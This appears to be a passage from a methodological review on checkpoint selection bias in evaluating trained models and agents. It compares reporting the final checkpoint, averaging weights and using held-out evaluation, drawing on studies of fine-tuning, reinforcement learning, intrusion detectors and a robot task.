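| Same session, SEED | Graph network | +6.2 points | −1.2 points |
| Same session, SEED | Simple network | +2.0 | −0.2 |
| Different sessions, SEED | Graph network | +8.1 | +4.5 |
| Different sessions, SEED | Simple network | +5.1 | +4.2 |
| Different sessions, SEED-IV | Graph network | +8.0 | +4.3 |
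| Different sessions, SEED-IV | Simple network | +6.2 | +2.2 |
| Different sessions, SEED-V | Graph network | +9.1 | +2.8 |
| Different sessions, SEED-V | Simple network | +4.7 | +0.2 |

In the same-session experiment, the search covered the same training steps and clips for both networks. The wider search still moved the comparison 4.3 points in the graph network's favour, while neither network's score clearly changed on the other clips. Each pool held only three clips per participant and session, so luck could have had a large effect. The same pattern appeared when Suo and colleagues left out the first 15 checkpoints, so the very early ones weren't responsible.

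When the training and test clips came from different sessions, part of the gain carried over to the other clips. The share ranged from about 5% for the simple network on SEED-V to about 80% for the same network on SEED, though the two smallest of these gains could be due to chance. The gain from selection should therefore not all be treated as luck. But the two pools came from the same person in the same session, so a checkpoint that suited that recording would do well on both. When Suo and colleagues chose checkpoints on a separate validation session, increasing the number of candidates from five to 80 made no clear difference for either network on any data set.

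### Intrusion detectors: the order survives but the lead shrinks

In *Where the Numbers Come From*, Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026) audited software that looks for attacks in records of a computer's processes, files and network connections. These detectors aren't agents either, but their developers also choose among checkpoints. In four of the nine released systems they inspected, the code used test labels to choose a checkpoint, a model or an alarm threshold. The other five had no documented advantage of this kind, so the biases in the nine systems' published scores can't all cancel when the systems are compared.

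Moon and colleagues measured the effect using 160 trained models, 40 for each combination of two detectors and two data sets, with seven checkpoints per model. Their score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector ranks real attacks above harmless activity.

| Data set | Detector | Checkpoint with the best test score | Final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| CADETS | Orthrus | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| CADETS | Velox | 0.33 | 0.18 |
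| THEIA | Orthrus | 0.57 | 0.27 |
| THEIA | Velox | 0.76 | 0.42 |

Without the test labels, average scores fell by between 0.16 and 0.33. The detectors kept the same order on both data sets, as the cancelling argument would predict, but the lead shrank from 0.19 to 0.10 on CADETS and from 0.19 to 0.15 on THEIA. Scores that relied on the test labels would have correctly shown readers which detector was best, but badly misled them about how well the detectors work.

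Moon and colleagues tested whether the final checkpoint was a poor one for every model by choosing each model's checkpoint according to the average scores of the other 39 models. The resulting average was within 0.04 of the final checkpoint's, so no single earlier stage of training was much better for all the models. Most of the extra score came from picking a different checkpoint for each model. Luck is a likely reason for that gain, although some models may have peaked at different times.

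A separate comparison tested ten detectors that analyse the network of connections between events against ten simpler ones. The network-based detectors looked far better when the researchers chose checkpoints by their error on harmless validation data. The two designs were much closer when the researchers used either the best test score or the final checkpoint. The validation rule had picked the first available checkpoint for six of the ten simpler models. A bad selection rule can also distort a comparison, even if it never uses the test labels.

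Choosing checkpoints with test labels also helped some methods more than others in *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* (2026), a study of software that spots unusual graphs. It raised the score of one recent method, GLADPro, from about 49 to 63 on one test, while four other detectors gained only about 3 points on another. Some of GLADPro's gain may be real, because labelled examples can help find a good checkpoint that can't be found with unlabelled ones. Another comparison in the study comes closer to measuring luck, because both selection rules used labels. Choosing and reporting on the same graphs added 3.64 points over choosing on different ones.

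### When the practice is defensible

The selection score is a reasonable basis for comparing methods if they were all evaluated on the same tasks with similar numbers of candidates, and the best method's lead is well above any likely difference in bias. Developers can check the comparison with little extra work by recomputing it at a fixed training step, since the probe scores are already in their logs. Sometimes they have only the logs to work with. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* switched off checkpoint saving for the mathematics runs on two of its three models, so the selected checkpoints could not have been tested on new problems afterwards.

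The selection score is an acceptable estimate of how well an agent works only if κ(K) × e is small compared with the differences that matter to the reader. A paper that uses it should say that the same score chose the checkpoint, and should give the number of tasks and the total number of candidates tried, including abandoned settings and training runs. Suo and colleagues also recommend showing the result for a fixed checkpoint beside the maximum. Publishing every probe score would let readers estimate the noise themselves.

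The software company's 62% doesn't qualify, because it is the best of 20 scores on only 50 faults. The 18-point gain over the starting version doesn't qualify either, because only the 62% was selected as the best of several scores.

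## The case for reporting the final checkpoint

A developer can avoid selection bias altogether by committing, before training starts, to a fixed run length and to reporting the last checkpoint, whatever it scores.

The software company's last checkpoint repaired 28 of the 50 faults in the selection set, or 56%. If the company had committed to reporting that checkpoint beforehand, it could have published the 56% as an unbiased estimate. It also would not have needed a selection set, so it could have tested the last checkpoint on all 250 non-training instances. That would have taken 250 attempts, compared with 1,200 for choosing a checkpoint on 50 instances and testing it on 200, and would have lowered the standard error from 3.5 points to about 3.1.

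In exchange, the company gives up the chance to keep a better checkpoint. The case for this view therefore depends on how much better the earlier checkpoints are and whether a developer can tell which ones are better.

Moon and colleagues made the final checkpoint the main rule in their audit of intrusion detectors because it involves no selection. In 26 of the 30 configurations in their broader comparison, the final checkpoint scored below the one with the best recorded test score. The median drop was 0.032 on their scale from 0 to 1. The drop was far larger in the four configurations they studied most closely.

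Some researchers report both the selected checkpoint and the final one. *Budget Internalization* (2026), which trained language models to reason within a limit on response length, made 18 training runs of 300 steps each and reports both the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy and the checkpoint at step 300. With either checkpoint, all 18 trained models beat the original model when responses had to be short and lost to it when responses could be long, so this finding doesn't depend on which of the two is reported.

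### Fixing the budget

The rule works only if the developer fixes the length of training in advance. A developer who watches the probe scores and stops the run after a good one has selected a checkpoint, even though it is also the last. So has a developer who trains with three different settings and reports the run with the highest final score. Moon and colleagues acknowledge a weakness of this kind in their own results. They took their training lengths and settings from an existing software package and could not establish how its developers had chosen them.

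The run's length also has to suit the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Developers usually lower it towards the end of a run so that the weights settle. A checkpoint saved before then can score well below the run's final checkpoint. In *Singularity-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can train other models, this last phase added 6.8 points to one run's score. Stopping a 300-step run at step 200 and calling the result "final" would underrate the method.

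Developers can also measure a budget in steps or in time, and the choice can change which method scores higher. *More Methods, Better Agents?* (Zhong, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares eleven reinforcement learning methods for training language-model agents, on four sets of tasks and with three sizes of model. Each of the 132 runs lasted 100 steps, and the main results come from step 100. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks carried out through text commands, a recent method called AgentOPSD succeeded 68.1% of the time, compared with 58.1% for the standard method, GRPO. But AgentOPSD's steps take longer. In the time GRPO needed for its 100 steps, AgentOPSD had reached only 37.6%.

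A budget in steps and a budget in hours are both reasonable, but they rank the methods in opposite orders. A team that chooses between them after seeing the results can still choose which method ranks first.

### What choosing gained in fine-tuning

The best evidence for keeping the last checkpoint comes from Chang and colleagues, who studied supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked examples. Their models, which had between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters, answered mathematics and common-sense questions rather than acting as agents.

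The main analysis covers 60 completed runs on mathematics, from 19 combinations of model, training settings and task. Each run saved between 10 and 31 checkpoints. Chang and colleagues varied only the number of validation questions used to choose a checkpoint: 32, 64, 128, 256 or the full set of about 310. Each larger set contained all the questions in the smaller ones, and the researchers averaged over 200 random orderings. They then scored the chosen checkpoints on separate test questions, 1,319 for one task and 500 for the other.

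They compared three ways of choosing:

- *Generated accuracy* has every checkpoint answer the validation questions and keeps the one with the most correct answers.
- *Checkpoint agreement* keeps the checkpoint whose answers most often match the most common answer among all the checkpoints, so it doesn't need to know which answers are correct.
- *Validation loss* keeps the checkpoint that gives the highest probability to the reference answers, without having it answer anything.

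Researchers who recommend a selection rule might mean that it improves with more data, that it beats another rule, or that it beats keeping the last checkpoint. Chang and colleagues tested these three claims separately. The table gives differences in test accuracy, in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Rule | Full validation set instead of 32 questions | Compared with validation loss | Compared with the final checkpoint |
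|---|---|---|---|
| Generated accuracy | +0.32 (0.10 to 0.56) | +0.71 (0.25 to 1.22) | +0.01 (−0.33 to 0.35) |
| Checkpoint agreement | +0.29 (0.11 to 0.50) | +0.85 (0.36 to 1.40) | +0.15 (−0.08 to 0.37) |
| Validation loss | +0.05 (−0.05 to 0.14) | – | −0.70 (−1.37 to −0.09) |

The third column shows that the extra questions and better rules only brought the choice back to about the level of the last checkpoint. Without that column, the first two would look like a good argument for careful selection. With 32 questions, choosing by generated accuracy was 0.31 points worse than keeping the last checkpoint, although the interval for that difference also includes zero.

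Choosing a checkpoint by validation loss can leave a developer with an undertrained agent. *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) reports fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld for 50 passes through the data. Validation loss was usually lowest within the first few passes and then rose steadily, while the agent's success rate could keep improving until much later. The last checkpoint isn't always a safe choice either, because the success rate occasionally dropped sharply at late checkpoints.

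Chang and colleagues repeated the comparison on 12 new runs with common-sense questions, using a procedure they fixed before training began. With 1,024 validation questions, selecting checkpoints by generated accuracy scored 1.05 points higher than selecting by validation loss, and 0.09 points higher than using the final checkpoint (interval −0.06 to 0.22). In another 12 runs on mathematics, with 1,024 new validation questions, the gain over the final checkpoint was 0.35 points (interval −0.36 to 1.34). A large validation set may make selection worthwhile, but 12 runs are too few to tell.

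They treat an interval that includes zero as inconclusive, not as evidence that two rules are equally good. Even so, given the main interval, an average gain of more than about a third of a point is unlikely in runs like these. The effect varied across the 19 combinations, with choosing by generated accuracy helping in nine and hurting in ten. To benefit from this, a developer would have to know beforehand which group a run belonged to, and the study offers no way to tell.

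### The matched-half test

Chang and colleagues also measured how large the gain would have looked if they had chosen and scored checkpoints on the same questions. For each of 75 runs, including some on common-sense questions, they randomly split the test questions into two halves 200 times. For each split, they chose the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on one half and compared it with the final checkpoint on both halves, then swapped the halves and repeated the comparison.

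On the half of the questions used to select it, the best checkpoint beat the final one by 1.33 points (0.92 to 1.80), but by only 0.05 points (−0.22 to 0.34) on the other half. Both comparisons used the same checkpoint and the same number of questions, so the difference comes from selecting and scoring on the same questions, and nearly all of the apparent improvement was luck.

They also report that the top-scoring checkpoint led the final one by 0.97 points on all the test questions together, which is close to what luck alone would produce. If a lead is pure luck, doubling the number of questions should divide it by √2, which would reduce the 1.33-point lead on half the questions to 0.94.

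Checkpoint agreement was less prone to this. Its apparent gain was 0.28 points on the half used for selection and −0.03 on the other half. It doesn't use the correct answers, so it has less opportunity to fit them, but it still adapts to the particular questions.

The median gap of 3.5 points between a run's best and worst checkpoints therefore overstates how much a developer can gain by choosing carefully. Some of the gap is luck, and some probably comes from weak early checkpoints, which a developer who keeps the last one would never have used.

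### When reinforcement learning goes wrong late

Fine-tuning on fixed examples is fairly stable. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from its own attempts, so a bad update produces worse attempts, which can produce worse updates. As a result, the agent can lose most of what it had learned.

Zhong and colleagues tested each of their 132 runs every five steps. Nine runs finished at least 20 points below their highest score. In one of them, a method called OCSD reached 85.0% on ALFWorld at step 60 and ended at 51.4%. Luck probably raised the peak a little, since it is the best of 21 scores, but the 34-point drop is much larger than the standard error of a 140-game test, which is about 4 points at most. The last three tests averaged 50.5%, so the low final score was not due to a single unlucky test.

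Another run shows how much the result can depend on the chosen training length. With the same tasks and model size, AgentOPSD reached 60.0% at step 35, scored no more than 4.3% in any of the six probes from step 45 to step 70, and finished at 79.3%. A team that had fixed the budget at 60 steps would have reported that the method barely works, even though neither its score nor the final 79.3% would have been biased by selection.

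Whether a collapse should count depends on what the score is for. A researcher comparing training methods may want to count it, since a method that sometimes destroys its own progress is worse than one that doesn't, and reporting the peak would hide the collapse. A company selling the agent would go back to step 60, so the score at step 100 would describe an agent that no customer will use.

*JaxNaviSim* (2026), a simulator and benchmark for steering ships, reports results for both each run's final checkpoint and selected checkpoints. The final checkpoints showed losses consistent with a decline late in training. Selecting checkpoints on data from October avoided the degraded ones.

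### Three rules on seven control tasks

In *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026) examined how well different rules cope with such declines. They trained agents with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method, on seven simulated control tasks, such as landing a spacecraft and making a two-legged robot walk, with 30 training seeds per task. Every update produces a new policy, the agent's way of choosing actions. A policy's return is the average total reward it collects per attempt.

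The team estimated the true return of every policy by running it from 500 starting states, and kept these separate from the states that the selection rules used. It could then say how good each rule's choice really was, using three measures:

- *Degradation* is how far the run has fallen from its best policy: (best − last) / (best − m), where m is the average return so far, or the last return if that is lower. It is 0 when the last policy is the best, and 1 when the last policy is no better than average.
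- *Selection accuracy* is how close the chosen policy comes to the best one: (chosen − worst) / (best − worst).
- *Selection efficiency* is the share of the training that was needed to reach the chosen policy's return for the first time.

Suppose that over 100 updates the worst return was 10, the average 50, the best 90 and the last 70. Degradation is then 20/40, or 0.5. The accuracy of keeping the last policy is 60/80, or 0.75. If the run first reached a return of 70 at update 40, the efficiency is 0.4, because the other 60 updates did not raise the final return.

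The first of the three rules keeps the last policy. One popular software library does this by default, so some researchers may report the last policy without having thought about it. The second rule keeps the policy with the best average over the 50 most recent training attempts. The third, a validation rule, tests policies in five additional attempts and keeps the best. To account for the extra computing this rule needs, Echevarrieta and colleagues calculated its accuracy against the best policy the run would have found if the validation time had gone into more training.

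Each run was divided into an early, a middle and a late phase, which gives 21 combinations of task and phase. The table shows the number of combinations in which the median over the 30 seeds was at least 0.75.

| Rule | High accuracy | High efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Last policy | 20 of 21 | 6 of 21 |
| Best on training data | 20 of 21 | 12 of 21 |
| Best on validation | 21 of 21 | 19 of 21 |

Keeping the last policy did quite well on accuracy, failing only in the early phase of a task with a simulated four-legged robot. However, the accuracy scale starts at the worst policy in the run, which may have learned almost nothing, and this makes high scores easier to reach. Medians also hide the individual runs that ended badly. Some of the low efficiency is due to the length of training rather than the rule itself. On the Hopper task, training continued long after the agent had stopped improving.

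Comparing the rules directly is more informative, so the next table shows how often the first rule in each pair chose a better policy than the second.

| Comparison | Degradation below 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.75 | Above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation beats last | 66% | 95% | 100% |
| Validation beats training data | 75% | 88% | 92% |
| Training data beats last | 44% | 61% | 80% |

Validation helped more in runs that had degraded more. Median degradation ranged from 0.02 on the spacecraft task to 0.44 on one of the walking tasks. Echevarrieta and colleagues conclude that the last policy can be good enough when degradation is very low.

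Training data is a poor substitute for validation. The 50 most recent attempts come from several successive policies, start from different states and include random actions the agent takes to explore. The resulting estimate changes slowly, so a decline often appears in it late or not at all.

### Validation within a cost limit

Testing every policy can cost more than training it, so Echevarrieta and colleagues recommend a validation rule with a budget. The developer first fixes five starting states and a limit, such as 20% of the cost of training. After every update, the program does the following:

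1. It adds the cost of the latest training step to the training total.
2. It estimates what another validation would cost, based on the most expensive validation attempts so far.
3. If the validation total would stay within 20% of the training total, it runs the new policy from the five starting states. Otherwise it skips the test.
4. If the new policy beats the best stored one, it replaces it.

On the two simplest tasks, this rule tested almost every policy. The library's usual schedule of one test every 10,000 steps missed good policies there, although testing them would have added little overhead. On harder tasks, the rule tested less often.

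The comparison slightly favours validation. Echevarrieta and colleagues tried 24 combinations of cost limit and number of attempts, and kept the one with the highest accuracy on the same runs that they then analysed. They tuned the training-data rule in the same way, but the last-policy rule has nothing to tune. The advantage is probably small, because the chosen combination did about as well on each task as the best combination for that task alone. The improvements in return are real, since the team measured them from separate starting states. The selected policy's average over the five validation attempts used to choose it would still be inflated.

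### When choosing is worth the trouble

The two studies' results come from very different runs, which probably explains why they seem to disagree. Selecting a checkpoint helps when the checkpoints differ by more than the probe's error.

Suppose a fine-tuning run has ten late checkpoints whose true accuracies have a standard deviation of half a point, and the probe's error is 1.3 points, which is plausible for about 300 questions. The top scorer's real lead over the average checkpoint is then about 0.3 points, according to the formulas for reliability. If training is still improving the model slightly, the last checkpoint may well lead by that much without any selection.

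In a reinforcement learning run that collapses, the true success rates might have a standard deviation of 20 points and the probe might have an error of 4 points. The reliability is then about 96%, and even a small test will be enough to rule out the collapsed checkpoints. Echevarrieta and colleagues found that ranking a run's policies on five attempts gave much the same order as ranking them on 500, with average rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.98 depending on the task. The correlation was lowest on the spacecraft task, where the last policy was usually close to the best anyway.

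The software company's run looks more like the fine-tuning case. Checkpoint 14 beat the last checkpoint by 31 repairs to 28, a difference of 6 points. If two checkpoints get different results on one fault in eight, as assumed earlier, that difference has a standard error of 5 points. A lead of that size is unremarkable for the best of 20 scores. The company had no good reason to prefer checkpoint 14 and could have reported the last one without giving up any improvement it could detect.

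The case for reporting the last checkpoint would be weaker if it had repaired only 12 of the 50. The company could decide in advance to keep the last checkpoint unless it scores at least 15 points, or three standard errors, below an earlier one. Small lucky leads would rarely trigger this exception, but a serious collapse would. If the company did go back to an earlier checkpoint, that checkpoint's probe score would be biased.

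### Averaging the last few checkpoints

Even without bias, a single final checkpoint can be misleading. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested whether language models benefit from training on artificial symbol sequences before real text. At step 10,000, one model appeared to gain 2.93 points on a grammar benchmark. Averaged over six checkpoints between steps 5,000 and 10,000, the effect was −0.28 points, and only two of the six showed a gain. The paper therefore averages scores over several checkpoints throughout.

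An average of scores describes a stretch of training rather than a model that anyone can use. To get a usable model, developers can average the weights instead. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *MaP*, a paper from Ant Group's Ling Team, take the most recent N checkpoints and average each weight across them:

θ̂ = (θ_T + θ_{T−1} + … + θ_{T−N+1}) / N,

where θ_T stands for all the weights of the latest checkpoint. They treat each checkpoint as an ideal set of weights plus random noise. If the noise in different checkpoints is independent, averaging divides its variance by N, so four checkpoints would halve the typical error in the weights. Real checkpoints only roughly meet that condition, because each one continues from the one before. As with the last checkpoint alone, no score influences the result, provided that the developer fixes N in advance.

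Wang and colleagues tested this during pre-training, the first stage of training, when a language model learns from general text. They measured how steadily scores rose with a rank correlation, which equals 1 if every later model scores higher and is near 0 if the order is random. Averaging four checkpoints improved the correlation on 13 of 14 benchmarks. It rose from 0.24 to 0.75 on a reading test but only from 0.33 to 0.34 on school mathematics problems, and it fell from 0.25 to 0.20 on a test of general knowledge. Averaging more checkpoints did not reliably help. On a programming benchmark, the correlation was 0.79 with eight checkpoints and 0.39 with twelve.

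Averaging checkpoints' weights can make the score curve steadier without making the scores more accurate. When developers average four checkpoints at a time, each averaged model shares three of them with the next, so their scores tend to move together. *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* (2025) also examines keeping the checkpoints separate and combining their outputs. This avoids any side effects of averaging weights, but the developer has to run several models for every answer.

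Both papers deal with pre-training, so the benefit for agents is less certain. Averaging is also better suited to small fluctuations than to a lasting decline. In the OCSD run that fell from 85% to 51%, the last three checkpoints were all poor, so averaging their weights would probably have produced another poor agent.

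## The case for a separate held-out evaluation after training

Reporting the last checkpoint avoids selection bias because the developer doesn't choose among checkpoints. A developer who wants to choose can retest the selected checkpoint on instances that weren't used for training or selection. The probes used for selection can then be small, frequent or even biased, as long as none of their scores is published as the result.

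In *For SALE*, Fujimoto, Chang and colleagues (2023) separate checkpoint selection from evaluation in reinforcement learning, where training and testing often use the same simulator and are easy to confuse. They call a test during training an "assessment" and reserve "evaluation" for tests entirely separate from training. Their algorithm, TD7, keeps the agent's policy fixed for up to 20 training episodes and saves it if its worst return is higher than that of the previously saved policy. The reported results come only from separate evaluation episodes using the saved policy.

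Early in training, TD7 assesses each policy on a single attempt. When it switches to 20 attempts per policy, it multiplies the stored policy's score by 0.9, because that score may be overfit to one attempt. This is a rough allowance for luck, and it affects only which policy TD7 keeps. On a two-legged walking task, TD7's evaluated return after five million steps was 7,397, compared with 6,519 for a version without checkpoints. On the other four tasks, the two versions' results were too close to separate. Lucky assessments can't explain the walking result, because the returns were measured on separate attempts.

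### The protocol

For the software company, the full procedure would be:

1. Divide the instances into training, selection and held-out sets before training begins. Keep near-duplicates, such as two reports of the same fault, in the same set.
2. Write down the selection rule, including how to break ties and what would exclude a checkpoint.
3. Train the agent and choose a checkpoint using only the selection set.
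4. Record the choice before running anything on the held-out instances.
5. Evaluate the chosen checkpoint once on the held-out instances. One evaluation can include several attempts at each instance if the engineers fix the number beforehand.
6. Run the starting version on the same instances under the same conditions.
7. Publish both scores, along with the number of candidates and every exclusion, rerun and departure from the plan.

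Dividing the data late can mean retraining models. *JaxNaviSim* first reported results for ship-steering agents whose checkpoints it had chosen on the test data. It then redid the comparison, training on January to September, choosing checkpoints on October and reporting on November and December. Three of its methods build on a checkpoint of a simpler model, and choosing that checkpoint on October data gave a different one in 8 of 12 runs, so all three methods had to be retrained in those eight runs. It took the second comparison to show that the original scores were nearly right. In the stored runs, choosing checkpoints on the test data had raised scores by only 0.13 percentage points on average and 0.32 at most.

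The base model needs its own run because a score from an old report or a public leaderboard may come from a different harness or a longer time limit. *Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit*, which trains a model to write code that redraws an image, gave every model the same 945 held-out images, sampling settings and token limit. The base model's code ran successfully 71.6% of the time and the chosen checkpoint's 92.7%. The standard training method reached 88.3% when given the same number of extra iterations as the new one, so it could also have produced much of the 21-point gain. One checkpoint, run twice on all 945 images, scored 81.9% and 83.1%, so a one-point difference between two models would be weak evidence that one is better.

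### Writing down the selection rule

The held-out score stays unbiased even if the engineers choose a checkpoint on a hunch, provided they haven't seen any held-out results. A written rule for choosing the checkpoint is evidence that they haven't, and it lets other people repeat the choice.

A rule to keep the highest-scoring checkpoint is rarely complete, because two checkpoints will often tie on 50 faults, and a developer may have good reasons to reject the top scorer. *Turbo Harness* (2026) trains a model to edit an agent's harness. In one run, the checkpoint at step 60 had the highest pass rate on 99 validation problems, 52.5%, but the paper excluded it because its entropy, a measure of how varied the model's outputs are, had fallen to 0.066, compared with about 0.45 to 0.59 at earlier checkpoints. The paper states this exclusion as part of its selection rule. Fixing a minimum entropy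 before training would be stronger, since it would leave no doubt about whether the checkpoint had some other fault.

*Paritok-4B* (2026) describes a model that shortens the text a coding agent has to read. Its developers compared the last five checkpoints on 100 examples and released the one from step 2,000, which was the only one to pass all four of their tests on real workloads. The final checkpoint had a fault in how it compressed different kinds of text. They warn that "a reader reproducing the sweep will land on step 2,200". The choice seems sensible, but outsiders can't reproduce it from the published numbers.

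Even a careful rule for choosing a checkpoint can fail. For *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a Tamil language model, the developers fixed their rule before the pilot runs. A checkpoint had to roughly match an earlier one at translation, do at least as well with tools, and pass a set of questions about its identity and about users in crisis. No checkpoint met all of these conditions. Those from step 700 onwards failed only one question, by accepting a user's false claim that the model had earlier called itself Gemma, a different model. The developers waived that question and chose the checkpoint from step 700.

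The developers list five departures from their plans, including testing on 100 sealed prompts instead of 200 and releasing step 700 although it met the sealed-prompt criterion against only one of two opponents. The release decision deserves the most attention because they made it after seeing the sealed results.

Suo and colleagues propose publishing a short record with any selected checkpoint. It lists the candidate checkpoints, the metric, the tie rule and the labels available for selection. It also includes the result for a fixed checkpoint and the result for a checkpoint chosen on separate validation data, both scored on the same trials.

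### What to freeze

The held-out comparison between the starting version and the chosen one measures the effect of training only if everything else stays the same. Engineers therefore have to keep the same instances and random seeds, grader, harness, time and token limits, and contents of any memory the agent updates.

Xiao (2026), in *ClawProBench*, put many of these controls into a benchmark of office-style tasks for agents. One part has 102 tasks and can keep changing, while another has 68 tasks that Xiao froze under a dated label in May 2026. Xiao publishes hashes, which are short codes computed from a file's contents, for the frozen tasks, their graders and the results. If anyone edits a task, its hash no longer matches the published one.

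Xiao's experiments suggest how much the harness can matter. Each of four models attempted the 68 tasks three times with each of four successive releases of a harness called OpenClaw. DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed 15 tasks on all three attempts with the April release and 25 with the May release. A single model's overall score varied by up to 0.052 across releases on a 0-to-1 scale, while the four models differed by at most about 0.041 within any one release. Some of this variation is chance, but if the company updated its harness between testing the starting version and testing checkpoint 14, the update's effect could be mistaken for a gain from training or could hide a real one.

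Switching harnesses had effects at least as large, and they depended on the model. Qwen3.6-Plus passed 30 tasks on all three attempts with one harness and 18 with another, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash did better with the harness on which Qwen did worst.

Time and token limits should be set in advance because an agent with more of either can solve more tasks. If the engineers see ten attempts run out of time and then double the limit, they have changed the test in response to the result. The rerun policy matters for the same reason. Engineers can legitimately rerun an attempt because a server crashed, but if they rerun one because it scored low and keep the better score, they are selecting results. Xiao allows reruns only for failures of the model provider or the harness, and labels the results accordingly. Of 68 entries for the larger part of the benchmark, 45 finished cleanly, 14 needed a rerun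 and 9 still contained failures.

An agent with a memory can turn held-out instances into training data. If it takes notes while repairing the first fault and reads them while repairing the second, the second is no longer a fresh test, and the score depends on the order of the instances. Xiao's protocol gives each attempt a new copy of the workspace and keeps caches, memories and earlier outputs separate. If the company sells an agent that has built up a useful memory, every attempt can start from the same saved copy of that memory.

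Developers can still see a frozen set while building their agents. Xiao chose the 68 tasks partly by trying candidates on six models and keeping those that distinguished between them, then released the tasks publicly, so other developers could tune their agents on them. Some models also have several clean runs on the frozen tasks, and Xiao uses each model's best run to compare the two parts of the benchmark, which is another form of selection. Other ways of combining the runs made little difference to that comparison.

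### Repairing a faulty grader

Graders have bugs, and engineers sometimes find them after the freeze. Suppose the company reads checkpoint 14's failures and finds three correct repairs that the tests rejected. If it fixes those three tests and raises the score, it has looked only for errors that lowered checkpoint 14's score. The tests may also have rejected correct repairs from the starting version and accepted broken repairs from both versions.

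Xiao keeps a record of repairs separate from the results. For each change to what a grader accepts, the record should include the hashes before and after, the affected results, the reason for any rerun, and whether earlier results will be rerun, withdrawn or kept only for diagnosis. The simplest approach for the company is to save every repair that each version produces. It can then apply the corrected tests to all of them without running an agent again, and publish the old and new scores together.

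Repairing the system under test produces a new version, which needs new test instances. *Testing Conversation Preservation Across LLM APIs* (2026) evaluated a set of rules for detecting when information disappears as a conversation passes between different providers' software. The researchers finalized the main rules before language-model agents designed the held-out tests from the written specification, without access to the rules' code. When the researchers later repaired some rules, they tested the repairs on four further sets and left the main held-out results unchanged.

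### Graders that change during training

Some training methods change the grader on purpose. *From Weak Task Specifications to Scientific Extraction Agents* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reads chemistry papers and fills in a structured record of each one. Over five rounds, a language model rewrote the agent's instructions in response to an evaluator's criticisms. The evaluator scored the records against a rubric and could add up to two criteria per round for recurring errors. It added four and later dropped one that had stopped being useful.

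Changing the rubric between rounds helps training but makes the scores unreliable for ranking checkpoints. If the agent scored 80 in round 2 and 78 in round 5, it might have become worse, or the rubric might have become stricter. Dong and colleagues therefore froze the final rubric after the last round and used it to rescore every saved checkpoint on separate selection papers before choosing one.

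The frozen rubric makes the scores comparable, but it may favour later checkpoints because it contains criteria that they had received feedback on and earlier checkpoints had not. It would therefore be a poor source for the published result. Dong and colleagues instead took their results from 50 other papers, graded with two fixed rubrics designed by experts.

| Version | Record quality | Scientific context |
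|---|---|---|
| Chosen checkpoints | 84.5 | 84.4 |
| Final checkpoints | 82.4 | 81.1 |

Selection seems to have raised the score by 2 to 3 points out of 100. Both versions were graded on papers that weren't used for selection, so selection didn't inflate the difference. But the difference comes from a single optimization run, and the choice at each stage relied on only two papers. Other differences of this size in the same experiment had 95% intervals 4 to 6 points wide.

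### The robot that scored 24, then 18

Jia's robot study followed most of the protocol and shows how tempting it can be to break the protocol. The task was to put a toy aubergine in a basket in simulation. The compressed model did well on recorded data but failed all 72 trials. Jia then repaired it by training it partly on the full-size model's successful attempts.

Jia split the simulator's 24 scene layouts equally between the two sets, committed to the step 8,000 checkpoint, and then ran that checkpoint and the two adjacent ones once each on the held-out layouts.

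| Version | Selection set (36 trials) | Held-out layouts (36 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed model before repair | 1 | 0 |
| Full-size model | 19 | 17 |
| Repaired, step 6,000 | 20 | 20 |
| Repaired, step 8,000 (chosen) | 24 | 18 |
| Repaired, step 10,000 | 20 | 21 |

The repair clearly worked, since successes rose from 0 to 18 on layouts not used in the repair. Measuring on the selection set would have put the gain at 23 successes, overstating it by 5 out of 36, or 14 percentage points.

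Reporting step 10,000 instead would have widened the lead over the full-size model from one trial to four. But step 8,000 had been chosen for its score on the selection set, and choosing step 10,000 for having the highest score on the held-out layouts would have made the held-out set a second selection set. If three checkpoints are equally good and their errors are independent, the best of their scores on 36 trials each is too high by about 2.5 successes on average. The excess would be smaller here because all three were tested on the same layouts, but the full-size model's score would not have been inflated this way because it had only one.

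Step 10,000 may be the better checkpoint, but showing that would require new layouts, and Jia had none left. Switching to it would therefore have deprived the study of its only unbiased test.

Running the neighbouring checkpoints did no harm, since Jia had already locked the choice and published all three scores. The neighbours' scores also help to explain the drop. All three checkpoints had trained on recordings from the selection layouts. If familiarity with those layouts had raised the winner's score, the neighbours should also have done worse on the held-out layouts, but they did as well or better. This suggests that most of the winner's drop was due to luck, although 12 layouts are too few to be sure. Jia ran the later experiments only on the selection layouts, and in one of them the chosen checkpoint scored 22 instead of 24.

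### Held-out learning curves

Researchers sometimes test many checkpoints on held-out instances to see how performance on new tasks changes over time. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* for agents whose model weights stay fixed while their memory, written skills or harness changes with experience. The agents learned only from tasks they had failed.

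For each benchmark, Zhao and colleagues reserved a held-out set before assembling the tasks the agent would learn from. At successive checkpoints, the agent attempted every held-out task once with its memory, skills or harness fixed. Nothing from these attempts went into later updates. One of the three systems, SkillOpt, accepts a change to its skills only if the change improves a validation score. The team also kept those validation tasks separate from the held-out set.

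The curves were mostly flat or falling. On tasks from a Reddit-like forum, an agent using the small model Qwen3.5-4B fell from 7 successes out of 27 to 2. On an online shopping benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 31.1 to 23.8 points out of 100. Some agents improved, such as Qwen3.5-27B with SkillOpt, which rose from 21.6 to 32.2 on the shopping tasks. But many of the agents could solve some tasks they had failed before, so success on those tasks would have been a misleading measure of progress.

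A curve like this is a fair result when researchers publish all of it, or when they compare the first and last points, whose positions they know in advance. Reporting the highest point as the agent's performance would be selection again. Suppose six equally good checkpoints each attempt the 27 forum tasks, and any two get different results on one task in eight. The highest score would then be too high by about 6 percentage points on average, even if the agent never trained on the tasks.

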